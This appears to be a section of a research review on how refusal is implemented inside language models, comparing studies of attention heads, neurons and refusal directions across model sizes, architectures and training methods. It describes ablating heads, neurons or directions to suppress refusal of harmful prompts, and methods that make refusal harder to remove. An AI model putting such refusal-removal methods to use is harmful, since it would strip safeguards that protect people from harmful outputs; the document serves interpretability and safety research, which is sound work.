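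The studies disagree about how concentrated the mechanism is, but their figures are not directly comparable because they count different things: heads, connections and features. Frank calls the mechanism sparse because a few heads stand out among hundreds. Cheng and colleagues describe their circuits as localised, though these contain hundreds or thousands of connections. Prakash and colleagues needed more than 2,500 features to change a third of Gemma-2-2B's replies. Ten heads make up 1.3% of those in Phi-4-mini, but each head can carry many features and have many connections, so a mechanism with few heads can still involve many features.

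The two studies also place the start of the mechanism at different depths. The six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat are in layers 5 to 10 of 32, while Frank's gate candidates are between 41% and 50% of the way through their models. The Llama researchers patched heads at a single template token, whereas Frank swapped each head's activations at every position the two prompts shared. The two sets of heads may do different jobs, with the earlier ones marking a request as harmful and the later ones acting on that information. Testing this would require using both methods on the same model.

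## What changes in a larger model of the same family?

A single attention head usually has less influence on refusal in a larger model than in a smaller one from the same family. Frank compared four pairs of models and found that the effect of the strongest head fell in every pair, by a factor of 1.3 to 57. The falls don't follow the number of heads, and two Llama models show the opposite change, which counts against the explanation that refusal spreads over more heads as a model grows. Larger interventions still work well in large models. Ablating a thousandth of the neurons suppresses refusal at least as well at 70 billion parameters as at 1 billion.

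### Twelve models

Frank ran two tests on single heads in each of twelve models, using 120 prompt pairs per model. For the interchange test, Frank chose the candidate head with the highest sum of average necessity and average sufficiency. High necessity alone can be enough for a head to be chosen, so the chosen head may not look like a gate. The directional test changes the part of a head's activation that lies along a direction separating sensitive prompts from controls. Its score is the resulting rise in the log-probability of the control prompt's continuation, in nats per token.

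| Model | Interchange candidate | Relative depth | Necessity | Strongest head in directional test | Effect (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 0.50 | 8.4% | L13.H2 | 1.015 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L27.H1 | 0.96 | 3.0% | L23.H15 | 0.039 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | L13.H7 | 0.41 | 3.4% | L13.H7 | 1.422 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L25.H1 | 0.89 | 2.4% | L18.H15 | 0.906 |
| Mistral-7B | L31.H22 | 0.97 | 1.0% | L31.H25 | 0.015 |
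| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 0.47 | 1.1% | L22.H7 | 0.137 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38.H14 | 0.90 | 1.9% | L24.H7 | 0.129 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | L19.H23 | 0.48 | 4.7% | L19.H23 | 0.110 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | L38.H25 | 0.95 | 2.6% | L24.H15 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | L56.H3 | 0.88 | 3.2% | L56.H3 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | L26.H40 | 0.33 | 2.0% | L23.H48 | 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | L79.H11 | 0.99 | 1.3% | L77.H5 | 0.016 |

The two tests identify the same head in only four of the twelve models. Frank checked only three of them (Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B) to see whether later heads depend on the candidate.

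Models of almost the same size can also differ. The strongest directional effect in Qwen2.5-7B is 60 times that in Mistral-7B, a larger gap than Frank found between small and large models of any one family. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts in tests by Armstrong and colleagues, so it may have little refusal for any head to influence.

A family's behaviour can also change between generations even when model size barely changes. In a small test with 24 prompt pairs, Frank found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 4% of political prompts and Qwen3-8B refused 33%, while the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 refused none. Comparing a small model from one generation with a large one from the next would mix such changes with the effect of size, so Frank compares sizes using pairs from the same generation.

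### Four pairs from the same generation

In Gemma-2, the strongest directional effect falls from 1.015 nats per token at 2 billion parameters to 0.129 at 9 billion, a factor of 7.9. In Phi-4, it falls from 1.422 at 3.8 billion to 0.083 at 14 billion, a factor of 17. In the smaller Phi model, intervening on the strongest head makes each token of the continuation about 4.1 times as probable, compared with 1.09 times in the larger one.

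The effect changes least in Qwen3, where it falls from 0.137 at 8 billion parameters to 0.105 at 32 billion (a factor of 1.3), and most in Qwen2.5, where it falls from 0.906 at 7 billion to 0.016 at 72 billion (a factor of 57).

Necessity also falls in three of the pairs, but by much less. It drops from 8.4% to 1.9% in Gemma-2, from 3.4% to 2.6% in Phi-4 and from 2.4% to 1.3% in Qwen2.5. It nearly triples in Qwen3, from 1.1% to 3.2%. From the interchange results alone, a researcher would conclude that single heads matter more in the larger Qwen3 model.

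The Llama results conflict more directly with the general pattern. The strongest directional effect is almost 10 times larger in Llama-3.3-70B (0.382) than in Llama-3.2-3B (0.039). These models come from different releases, so the comparison needs caution, but it is still evidence against a general rule that heads lose influence with size. Necessity falls from 3.0% to 2.0%, so the two tests again give conflicting results.

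### Heads close to the output

In all four pairs, the interchange candidate has a greater relative depth in the larger model. Its depth rises from 50% to 90% in Gemma-2, 41% to 95% in Phi-4, 47% to 88% in Qwen3 and 89% to 99% in Qwen2.5. (Frank lists 79% for Phi-4, but layer 38 of 40 is 95%.) The strongest head in the directional test is also relatively deeper in each larger model, though by only seven percentage points in Gemma-2.

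A gate has to influence later heads, but the candidate in Qwen2.5-72B is in the last layer, so there are no later heads for it to influence. The candidate in Phi-4 has one layer after it and the one in Gemma-2-9B has three, so neither can start a long chain of amplifiers like those in the smaller models. The late positions of these candidates therefore don't show that the gate moves towards the output as a model grows.

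These heads may instead help choose the words of the reply. The interchange score depends on the probability of a particular text, so a head that only affects wording can score well. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search for refusal directions because of a similar concern. All four of the larger models' candidates are in that last fifth, so the apparent shift may mean that the test selects a different kind of head in larger models.

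In Llama the trend is again the opposite, and the candidate's depth falls from 0.96 in the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.33 in the 70-billion one. The 0.96 figure depends heavily on the prompts. With 16 prompt pairs, the candidate in the smaller model was L13.H18, near the middle, and with 120 it was L27.H1, in the last layer. Frank treats this shift as a reason to use at least 120 pairs. The shift also suggests that a candidate's depth can change a lot even when the model stays the same.

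### Do more heads share the work?

Larger models have more attention heads, so each head may contribute less to refusal. If all heads contributed equally and their contributions added up, the effect of a single head would be inversely proportional to the number of heads, so tripling the number of heads would cut each head's effect to a third.

The head counts in the comparison table are the number of layers times the heads per layer in each model's published configuration. The ratios are calculated from those counts and Frank's results, and do not appear in the paper.

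| Pair | Heads, smaller model | Heads, larger model | Growth in heads | Fall in strongest directional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 208 | 672 | 3.2× | 7.9× |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 768 | 1,600 | 2.1× | 17× |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 1,152 | 4,096 | 3.6× | 1.3× |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 784 | 5,120 | 6.5× | 57× |
| Llama, 3B and 70B | 672 | 5,120 | 7.6× | none (rises 9.8×) |

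In none of the model pairs does the effect fall in proportion to the growth in the number of heads, as it would if the heads shared it equally. In Gemma-2, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5, it falls between 2.4 and 8.7 times as much as the number of heads grows, while in Qwen3 it falls much less than equal sharing would imply. Phi-4 has the smallest growth in heads but the second-largest fall in the effect.

In the necessity results, however, the selected head stands out more in the larger Qwen2.5 model. It accounts for 2.4% of the gap between sensitive and control prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% in Qwen2.5-72B. If all heads contributed equally, each would account for 0.13% in the 7B model, which has 784 heads, and 0.02% in the 72B model, which has 5,120. The selected heads therefore contribute about 19 and 67 times an equal share. By this measure, the selected head also stands out more in the larger Phi,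 Qwen3 and Llama models, and less only in Gemma-2. We would expect some of this increase even if the mechanism stayed the same, because the highest of 5,120 values tends to be further from the average than the highest of 784. Still, these results give no sign that refusal becomes more evenly spread across heads in larger models.

Redundancy could explain why the directional effect falls faster than the number of heads grows. Several heads may carry the same signal, so interfering with one changes little while the rest remain. Later heads may also compensate for the intervention by contributing more, which researchers call self-repair.

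Suppose a head contributes 1 unit to refusal in both a small and a large model. When a researcher removes it from the small model, later heads compensate for 0.2 units, so the measured effect is 0.8. In the large model, they compensate for 0.9 units, so the measured effect is 0.1. The measured effect falls by a factor of eight, about as much as in Gemma-2, although the head's contribution is the same in both models.

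In Frank's knockout tests, one later head in each of the three models contributed more after the gate was removed, which hints at self-repair. But the models come from different families, and their larger counterparts weren't tested this way, so we can't tell whether this compensation grows with model size.

A better test would compare groups of heads in both models of a pair. If refusal is spread across more heads in the larger model, changing a single head should have a smaller effect there, while changing a large enough group should have a similar effect in both models. Frank changed groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, where refusal already seemed to be spread over several layers, but did not do so in Phi-4.

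### The missing baseline

Frank also doesn't divide the directional effects by each model's baseline gap between sensitive and control prompts, which makes them hard to compare across models. If the strongest head in one model closes 0.5 nats per token of a 5-nat gap, and the strongest head in another closes 0.1 of a 1-nat gap, the raw effects differ by a factor of five even though both heads close 10% of the gap.

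Necessity accounts for the gap, which may be one reason it falls less. The two tests also alter a head in different ways, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much the gap matters.

For Qwen3-8B, we can work out the gap from other figures in the paper. Frank gives the product of L17.H17's necessity and sufficiency before dividing either by the gap, which is 9.18 × 10⁻⁴. As shares of the gap, the two are 1.127% and 0.336%, so

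gap² = 9.18 × 10⁻⁴ / (0.01127 × 0.00336) ≈ 24.2

gap ≈ 4.9 nats

If the two tests use the same unit, the head with the strongest directional effect in Qwen3-8B, 0.137, closes about 2.8% of this gap. Frank reports that the same head closed 8.8% on the 24 prompt pairs from the initial search. The choice of prompts can change the result by a factor of three within one model, which is more than the difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Without the gap for Qwen3-32B, it isn't clear whether the strongest head closes a larger or smaller share in the larger model.

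The search for heads may also miss more in larger models. In Qwen3-8B, Frank ran the interchange test on ten of the 1,152 heads. If he also tested ten heads in the other models, the test covered 4.8% of the heads in Gemma-2-2B but only 0.2% in Qwen2.5-72B. A strong head would be easier to overlook in the larger model, and missing it would make the effect appear to weaken with size.

### How Frank's claims changed

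Frank made stronger claims about size in the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 than in the current text of the paper. In the abstract, Frank claims that the gate and amplifiers are single heads in smaller models but become bands of heads across adjacent layers in larger ones, and that the interchange results detect the same arrangement in all twelve models.

The current version of Frank no longer claims that single heads turn into bands. The nine models without a knockout test were only screened to identify candidates. Those screens don't establish a shared mechanism, and Frank explicitly makes no claim that individual heads correspond between models.

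The evidence supports the more cautious version. An earlier table of the four pairs lists a range of layers, 24 to 38, for Phi-4 and a single layer for each of the other three larger models. That range covers 15 of Phi-4's 40 layers, so "adjacent" is a loose description. In the current table, the interchange test selects a head in layer 38 and the directional test selects one in layer 24, so the supposed band may partly reflect the two tests selecting heads in different layers.

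Frank also withdrew an earlier suggestion that the candidates are deeper in larger models because these models need more layers to recognise sensitive content before they can act on it. The current text describes the change in depth without explaining it, and Frank notes that a different choice of target might give a different pattern. Withdrawing the explanation was sensible, since linear probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts within the first third of the layers in some mid-sized models.

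The abstract claims that ablating single heads misses gates that interchange finds, which would make interchange the only reliable way to examine large models. But showing that ablation misses a gate requires independent evidence that the head is a gate, and Frank has none for any of the large models. The current text makes the weaker claim that interchange remains informative, because the selected heads in both models above 70 billion parameters still have positive necessity. This is limited evidence, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be positive even if none of the heads has a real effect.

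### Ablating a fixed share of neurons

Another approach intervenes on many components at once, and on more of them in larger models. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) ablated individual neurons in eight instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. A neuron here is one of the numbers an MLP block computes before writing its output to the residual stream.

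Their method, contrastive neuron attribution, applies the idea behind the refusal direction to single neurons. They record each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and compute

δ = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

They then select the 0.1% of neurons, across all layers, with the largest δ in either direction. They leave out neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt. They ablate the selected neurons by multiplying the neurons' activations by 0.

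The team measured refusal on 100 harmful prompts from a public benchmark, using a keyword classifier. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to select neurons in one run, and eight of each in another. The table gives refusal rates in percent, before and after ablation. Each neuron count is 0.1% of the total in the model's published configuration.

| Model | Neurons ablated | Refusal, 100 prompts of each kind | Refusal, eight prompts of each kind |
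|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 131 | 90 → 34 | 43 → 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 229 | 84 → 47 | 58 → 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 459 | 90 → 34 | 89 → 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2,294 | 86 → 18 | 73 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 251 | 93 → 12 | 97 → 26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 396 | 90 → 58 | 93 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 530 | 87 → 2 | 83 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,365 | 78 → 8 | 66 → 5 |

Ablation lowers refusal in every model. According to the abstract, the reduction is over 50%, but in the first run refusal fell by only 44% in Llama-3.2-3B and 36% in Qwen2.5-3B.

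On average, the method is at least as effective on larger models. In the first run, the four small models refused 38% of the prompts on average after ablation, compared with 16% for the four larger ones. In the second run, the averages were 27% and 9%. The trend isn't smooth, since both 3-billion-parameter models kept more of their refusals than the smallest model in their family, and Qwen2.5-72B kept slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B in the first run.

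Comparisons between individual models need caution because baseline refusal rates differed between the two runs. Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of the prompts before ablation in one run and 43% in the other. The choice of neurons has no effect on a model before ablation, so something else must have differed between the runs, such as the prompt format or the scoring. Herring and colleagues instead attribute such differences to the smaller set of prompts they used to select neurons.

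The keyword classifier may also exaggerate the effect, especially in Llama. Keyword-based refusal fell by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models. When the team had a judge model rate how far each reply complied with the harmful request, the scores rose by an average of only 6% in Llama and 31% in Qwen. Many Llama replies seem to have lost their refusal phrases without becoming much more useful to the person asking. The team gives only family averages for the judge's scores, which aren't enough to confirm the trend with model size.

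The ablated models kept their general abilities, and their accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed within one point of normal. Steering with a vector in the residual stream at full strength reduced accuracy to nearly zero and made most models repeat themselves. The keyword classifier counted 98% of Qwen2.5-72B's degraded replies as refusals.

### Neurons before and after instruction tuning

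Herring and colleagues also selected and ablated neurons in the base version of each model, which has had no instruction tuning. They found neurons with similar differences in activation, but ablating them usually changed refusal by only a few points. They conclude that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in their late layers, and that instruction tuning connects this distinction to refusal.

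Most of the base models could not have shown a large fall in refusals, however, because they rarely refused before ablation. The base versions of the three smaller Llama models refused 2% to 4% of the prompts. Larger models refused more often, with rates of 12% for Llama-3.1-70B and 35% for Qwen2.5-72B. Ablation lowered the Qwen2.5-72B rate to 21%, a relative fall of 40%. In the matching run on instruction-tuned models, with eight prompts of each kind, the smallest relative fall was 53%. The conclusion that base models have no refusal mechanism to ablate is therefore weakest for Qwen2.5-72B.

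Amplifying the neurons avoids this problem, since a model that rarely refuses can still refuse more. The team doubled the activations of the selected neurons while asking how to pick a lock. The base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B still did not refuse. Of the instruction-tuned versions, Llama refused more firmly, but Qwen started repeating itself. This test used one question and two small models, so it is weak evidence about larger ones. *Model Neuroscience*, Nous Research's summary of the same work, lists the damage from amplification as an open problem.

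The selected neurons lie mostly in late layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the top 200 are in the last three of 16 layers, and in Qwen2.5-3B, 95% are in the last quarter. But neurons that respond to national capitals or to grammatical agreement are concentrated there too. The method favours neurons with large changes in activation, and these may be more common near the output for any task. The selected neurons' late position is therefore weak evidence about which layers determine whether a model refuses.

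The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B share only 17 of their top 200 neurons, and those of Qwen2.5-3B share 28. Even 17 is well above chance, although the team emphasises how many neurons tuning replaces. Two random sets with the same concentration in the last three layers of Llama-3.2-1B would share about one neuron there.

These layer-by-layer results cover only the two small models. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, a plot by Nous Research shows 200 selected neurons spread over 15 layers, from layer 11 to layer 31. This range is wider than the final tenth of the layers, where the paper places the mechanism, although the plot may include only a few neurons from the earlier layers. The plot also corrects an error in the paper, which lists 16 layers for this model instead of 32.

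### A similar share, but more components

In Qwen2.5, the strongest effect of any single attention head is 57 times smaller at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but ablating 0.1% of the neurons still removes most refusals in the larger model. The interventions' different sizes may explain much of this contrast. One head is a much smaller part of the larger model, while 0.1% of the neurons means 530 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2,365 in the 72-billion-parameter one.

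Cheng and colleagues traced refusal circuits in three models from different families. Each circuit includes roughly the same share of the model's possible connections, but the largest model's circuit has far more connections. The proportion of a model involved in refusal may therefore stay roughly constant while the number of components grows.

Herring and colleagues' data can't confirm this, because they fixed the share at 0.1% and didn't look for the smallest share that works. Perhaps 500 neurons would be enough in Qwen2.5-72B, or 0.02% in every model. They also didn't ablate random sets of neurons of the same size, which would show how much of the effect depends on which neurons are chosen. Finding the smallest effective set in both models of a pair would show whether the number of neurons needed for refusal grows with model size.

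## Is the cause size, or architecture and training?

Retraining a model at the same size can change which components carry refusal and how many directions a researcher must remove to stop it. Developers often train their small and large models differently, so an apparent effect of size may come from training. Attention design also varies between models, but there is little evidence that it affects refusal. None of the studies described so far varies size alone, so they can't isolate its effect.

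### Heads that share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, groups of heads share them to save memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads in each layer but two sets of keys and values, so six query heads share each set.

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a model's architecture affects how concentrated its circuits are more than its parameter count does. If that also holds for refusal, two models could have very different refusal circuits for reasons unrelated to size.

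Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, on three tasks that don't involve refusal. In the first, the model reads a sentence in which John gives something to the other person mentioned, and has to supply that person's name. In the second, it continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. In the third, it recalls simple facts, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh ablated attention heads in descending order of importance and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance.

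| Model | Naming the recipient | Repeated sequence | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 needs fewer ablations on every task, and the difference between the families is much larger than the difference between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. (Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-sequence task in the first place.)

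But an ablation may not remove the same amount in both families. In Qwen2.5, Venkatesh seems to have removed whole sets of shared values, which disables every query head that uses them. The head numbers support this. Counting from 0, the top heads for factual recall are number 7 in the smallest Qwen model, 6 in the middle one and 0 in the largest. Each is the first head in its group, as we would expect if all heads in a group had the same score and the results listed only the first.

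In that case, one ablation in Qwen2.5 removes six or seven query heads. The repeated-sequence task then takes up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 22 and 28 in the Pythia models of similar size. The naming task also takes more heads in Qwen2.5. Only factual recall is still more concentrated in Qwen2.5, although it took just four ablations in Pythia-6.9B when Venkatesh tested all the facts that model could recall.

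Another reason for doubt is that, in the two larger Qwen models, the most important head is in the first layer for both naming and factual recall. Every later layer builds on the first, so removing a quarter or half of its attention values could damage the model's processing of almost any text. Venkatesh found that removing a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but that is a poor comparison for removing one in the first layer.

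The abstract of *Architecture, Not Scale* also claims that factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck above a critical size. The paper's text says that Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight ablations, but the detailed results give one, the same as for the larger models. The layer results support the claim better. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer cut factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest.

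Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Separating these from attention design would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The study also leaves open whether the pattern holds for safety-relevant behaviours.

### An apparently opposite result

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) seem to find that single heads matter less under grouped-query attention. For each of six models, they took 30 reasoning problems the model had answered correctly, set the output of one head at a time to zero at three depths, and counted how many answers changed. Zeroing the most influential head changed 43% to 63% of answers in the models they label as multi-head, but only 20% in the two they label as grouped-query.

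Differences in method could produce such a contrast. Suppose a model with grouped-query attention has six query heads that share one set of values, and each head adds 1 to the score of the right answer. Removing the shared values lowers the score by 6, so the circuit appears to depend on a single part. Setting one head's output to zero lowers it by only 1, because the other five still work, so the same circuit appears distributed.

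The tasks differ as well. Venkatesh measured simple recall and copying, while Usama and Chang used questions about mathematics, science, common sense and misconceptions.

A bigger problem is that Usama and Chang appear to have mislabelled three of the six models. Venkatesh describes Qwen2.5 as using grouped-query attention at every size, and the models' published configurations confirm this. The configuration of the first Gemma 2B has even more sharing, with a single set of keys and values for all the query heads in a layer.

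| Model | Label in the study | Shares keys and values? | Largest effect of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | Yes | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | No | 46.7% |
| Gemma 2B (first generation) | Multi-head | Yes | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-head | Yes | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | Yes | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grouped-query | Yes | 20.0% |

With the labels corrected, SmolLM2-1.7B is the only model with standard multi-head attention, and its result falls in the middle of the range for the others, so the apparent conflict disappears. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that removing one head can have a very large effect.

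The choice between the two designs also can't explain why the strongest head's influence on refusal usually falls as models in a family get larger. All ten models in the five pairs that Frank compared use grouped-query attention, according to their configurations. The number of query heads per set stays at two in Gemma-2 but rises from three to four in Phi-4, from seven to eight in Qwen2.5, from four to eight in Qwen3 and from three to eight in Llama. These increases don't match the changes in influence, since the strongest head lost the most influence in Qwen2.5, where the number barely changes, and gained influence in Llama, where it changes most.

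### Three ways to train the same model

The evidence that training has an effect is much better. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using three methods: supervised fine-tuning, ORPO (a form of preference optimisation), and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which the sample answers first explained why a request was safe or harmful.

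The team then patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The table lists the components with the most notable effects. Components with positive numbers promote refusal, and those with negative numbers suppress it.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP block in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over MLP blocks |
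| Gemma-2-9B | Spread over heads and MLP blocks (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP blocks in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Spread over heads and MLP blocks (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP blocks, which promote refusal | MLP block in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP block in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the most influential component changes from an attention head that works against refusal to an MLP block that promotes it. If the same difference appeared between two released models of different sizes, a researcher might easily attribute it to size.

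The models also differ from each other. MLP blocks dominate in Qwen3-8B under every training method tested, while supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal widely in Gemma-2-9B. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such differences to architecture, but the base models also differ in their pretraining data. The team suggests that distillation may have shaped Gemma-2-9B's representations but did not test this.

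Training also affected which layers were best for changing refusal, even in models of the same size. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations in layers 27 to 31 after supervised fine-tuning and in layers 22 to 26 after reasoning-augmented fine-tuning. Steering at these layers worked better than steering at the layers with the largest patching effects. In the reasoning-trained model, steering at layers 22 to 26 lowered the rate of unsafe replies by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points at the layers with the largest patching effects.

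The comparison doesn't fully isolate the training method, because the ORPO models trained on 11,179 prompts and the others on 20,000. The reasoning-trained models also write out their reasons before they refuse, so the refusal may not be determined by the end of the prompt. Some of the apparent difference in mechanism could be a difference in when the refusal is determined.

The rankings of individual components also need caution, especially in Gemma-2-9B. When the team resampled the prompts, the rank correlations were only 0.45 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for reasoning-augmented fine-tuning. We would expect this if many components have similar effects, because small changes in the data can then reorder them.

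Even so, the behavioural differences are too large to dismiss. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B refused 36.0% of harmless prompts that look dangerous. It refused 31.6% after ORPO and 0.8% after reasoning-augmented fine-tuning.

### Adding refusal directions through training

Training can also change how many directions refusal depends on. In Wollschläger and colleagues' work, larger Qwen2.5 models seemed to support more refusal directions, perhaps because they are wider. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) added directions through training, without making the model wider.

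Their method works in rounds. They search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, then remove it and every direction from earlier rounds while they train the model to refuse harmful prompts. The model can no longer use the old directions, so it has to learn another way to refuse. On harmless prompts, they remove nothing and train the model to keep its original answers. To remove several directions at once, they use

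x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. When Q has one column, this is the same as ordinary ablation.

Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds of training on Llama-3-8B. Before this training, removing one direction stopped most refusals. Afterwards, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful replies from 0% to only 1%. In a control run, they removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on the older ones. Removing all ten directions from that model raised the share to 97%.

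The trained model may have fewer than ten working refusal directions. When Coalson and Hong added them, only five of the ten lowered compliance with harmless requests below 80%, and three of those lowered it below 10%. Only the first five were noticeably active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures, such as nonlinear operations. The 1% figure was also measured with all ten directions removed, the same condition under which the last round of training rewarded the model for refusing.

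These reservations affect the count more than the main result. Llama-3-8B first depended on one removable direction to refuse, then refused without any of ten, while its number of layers and heads, and its width, stayed the same.

The method also helped a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, in which the average success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompt fell from 54.8% to 1.2% over the first seven rounds. This suggests that even a small model can learn several refusal mechanisms if its training rewards them. Larger size might still make them easier to learn, but finding more refusal directions in a larger model does not by itself show that size produced them.

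### What a model learned earlier

The effect of refusal training also depends on what the model learned earlier. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes models that learned two artificial copying tasks and then learned to refuse one. The researchers varied the balance between the tasks during pretraining, then used activation patching to locate refusal.

With a balanced curriculum, refusal depended on the input to the keys in one layer's attention block, but not on that layer's MLP block. With an imbalanced curriculum, it depended on the keys, the values and the MLP block. In both cases, refusal training reused the components that had mattered most for the original tasks. These tasks are far simpler than judging a harmful request, but the result gives a plausible reason why the same safety training could produce different circuits in two base models.

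The order of later training stages also matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions a model can't answer. Its researchers trained their own versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B because they worried that differences between released models might reflect their training history.

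Teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order taught both kinds of refusal while preserving ability and accuracy. Developers rarely publish enough detail to check whether their small and large models went through the same training stages in the same order.

### Generations, pruning and distillation

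Models that share a family name can be trained very differently. In Frank's screen of 24 political prompts, Qwen3-8B refused eight and the Qwen3.5 models refused none. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few prompts.

Models from one generation may also be made in different ways. Developers sometimes make a small model by pruning a larger one, which means removing some of its weights or components. They may also use distillation, in which they train the small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs.

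Google reports that it pretrained Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with distillation, but Gemma-2-27B with ordinary next-token prediction. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, then trained them further on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Alibaba post-trained Qwen3-8B with distillation, but used a longer process with several stages of reinforcement learning for Qwen3-32B.

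Pruning or distilling a small model from a larger one could bias a size comparison in either direction. The small model may inherit representations from the larger one, which would make the two more alike than models trained separately. But pruning or distillation may also change the refusal mechanism, which would make size appear to matter more than it does.

The 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models are relatively fair to compare because both were trained by distillation. The 27-billion-parameter model was not distilled, and it behaved differently in the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues. It needed a much weaker push to refuse, and it became repetitive when they ablated its own refusal direction. Distillation might explain the difference, but so might size, and no experiment has separated the two effects.

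### What compression does to the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested pruning directly. They pruned Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, searched for each compressed model's refusal direction, and compared it with the original model's. They used two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda pruning is based on both the size of each weight and how active its input is on a set of sample texts, which were either safety-related or general. They also tested quantization, which keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely.

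| Model | Compression | Cosine similarity to the original direction | Source of the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | Different layer and token |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, safety texts | 0.35 | Different layer and token |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, general texts | 0.54 | Same layer, different token |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, safety texts | 0.73 | Different layer |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, general texts | 0.90 | Same layer and token |
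| Both | Quantization, two methods | 0.99 or more | Same layer and token |

Chhabra and Khalili found that every compressed model still had a single direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it lowered refusal of harmful prompts, and adding it caused refusal of harmless ones. Pruning changed the direction in every case, while quantization barely changed it. Armstrong and colleagues had to store the weights of the 70-billion-parameter models they studied at lower precision, and the quantization result is some evidence that this did not distort their findings, although Chhabra and Khalili tested only much smaller models.

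The low similarities after pruning probably overstate how much the mechanism changed. In four of the five pruned models, the search chose a different layer or token, and directions from different layers or tokens can differ even within one unmodified model. The fifth kept the same layer and token, and its similarity is 0.90. Comparing the directions at the original layer and token in every pruned model would show how much of the change comes from the search.

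A model's refusal direction can change greatly while its refusal behaviour stays nearly normal, although Chhabra and Khalili link the change in direction to a loss of safety. In Llama-2-7B, pruning with safety texts left the refusal direction with a similarity of only 0.35 to the original, yet the share of ordinary harmful requests that the model answered rose only from 16% to 17%. Magnitude pruning produced almost the same similarity but raised that share to 60%.

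These results don't transfer directly to Llama-3.2. Chhabra and Khalili set half of the weights to zero and did not retrain the models, while Meta trained its pruned models extensively and then taught them to follow instructions and refuse. That later training could restore the old refusal direction or create another. The study also did not test distillation, so the effect of distillation on refusal remains unknown.

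### Refusal behaviour within and across families

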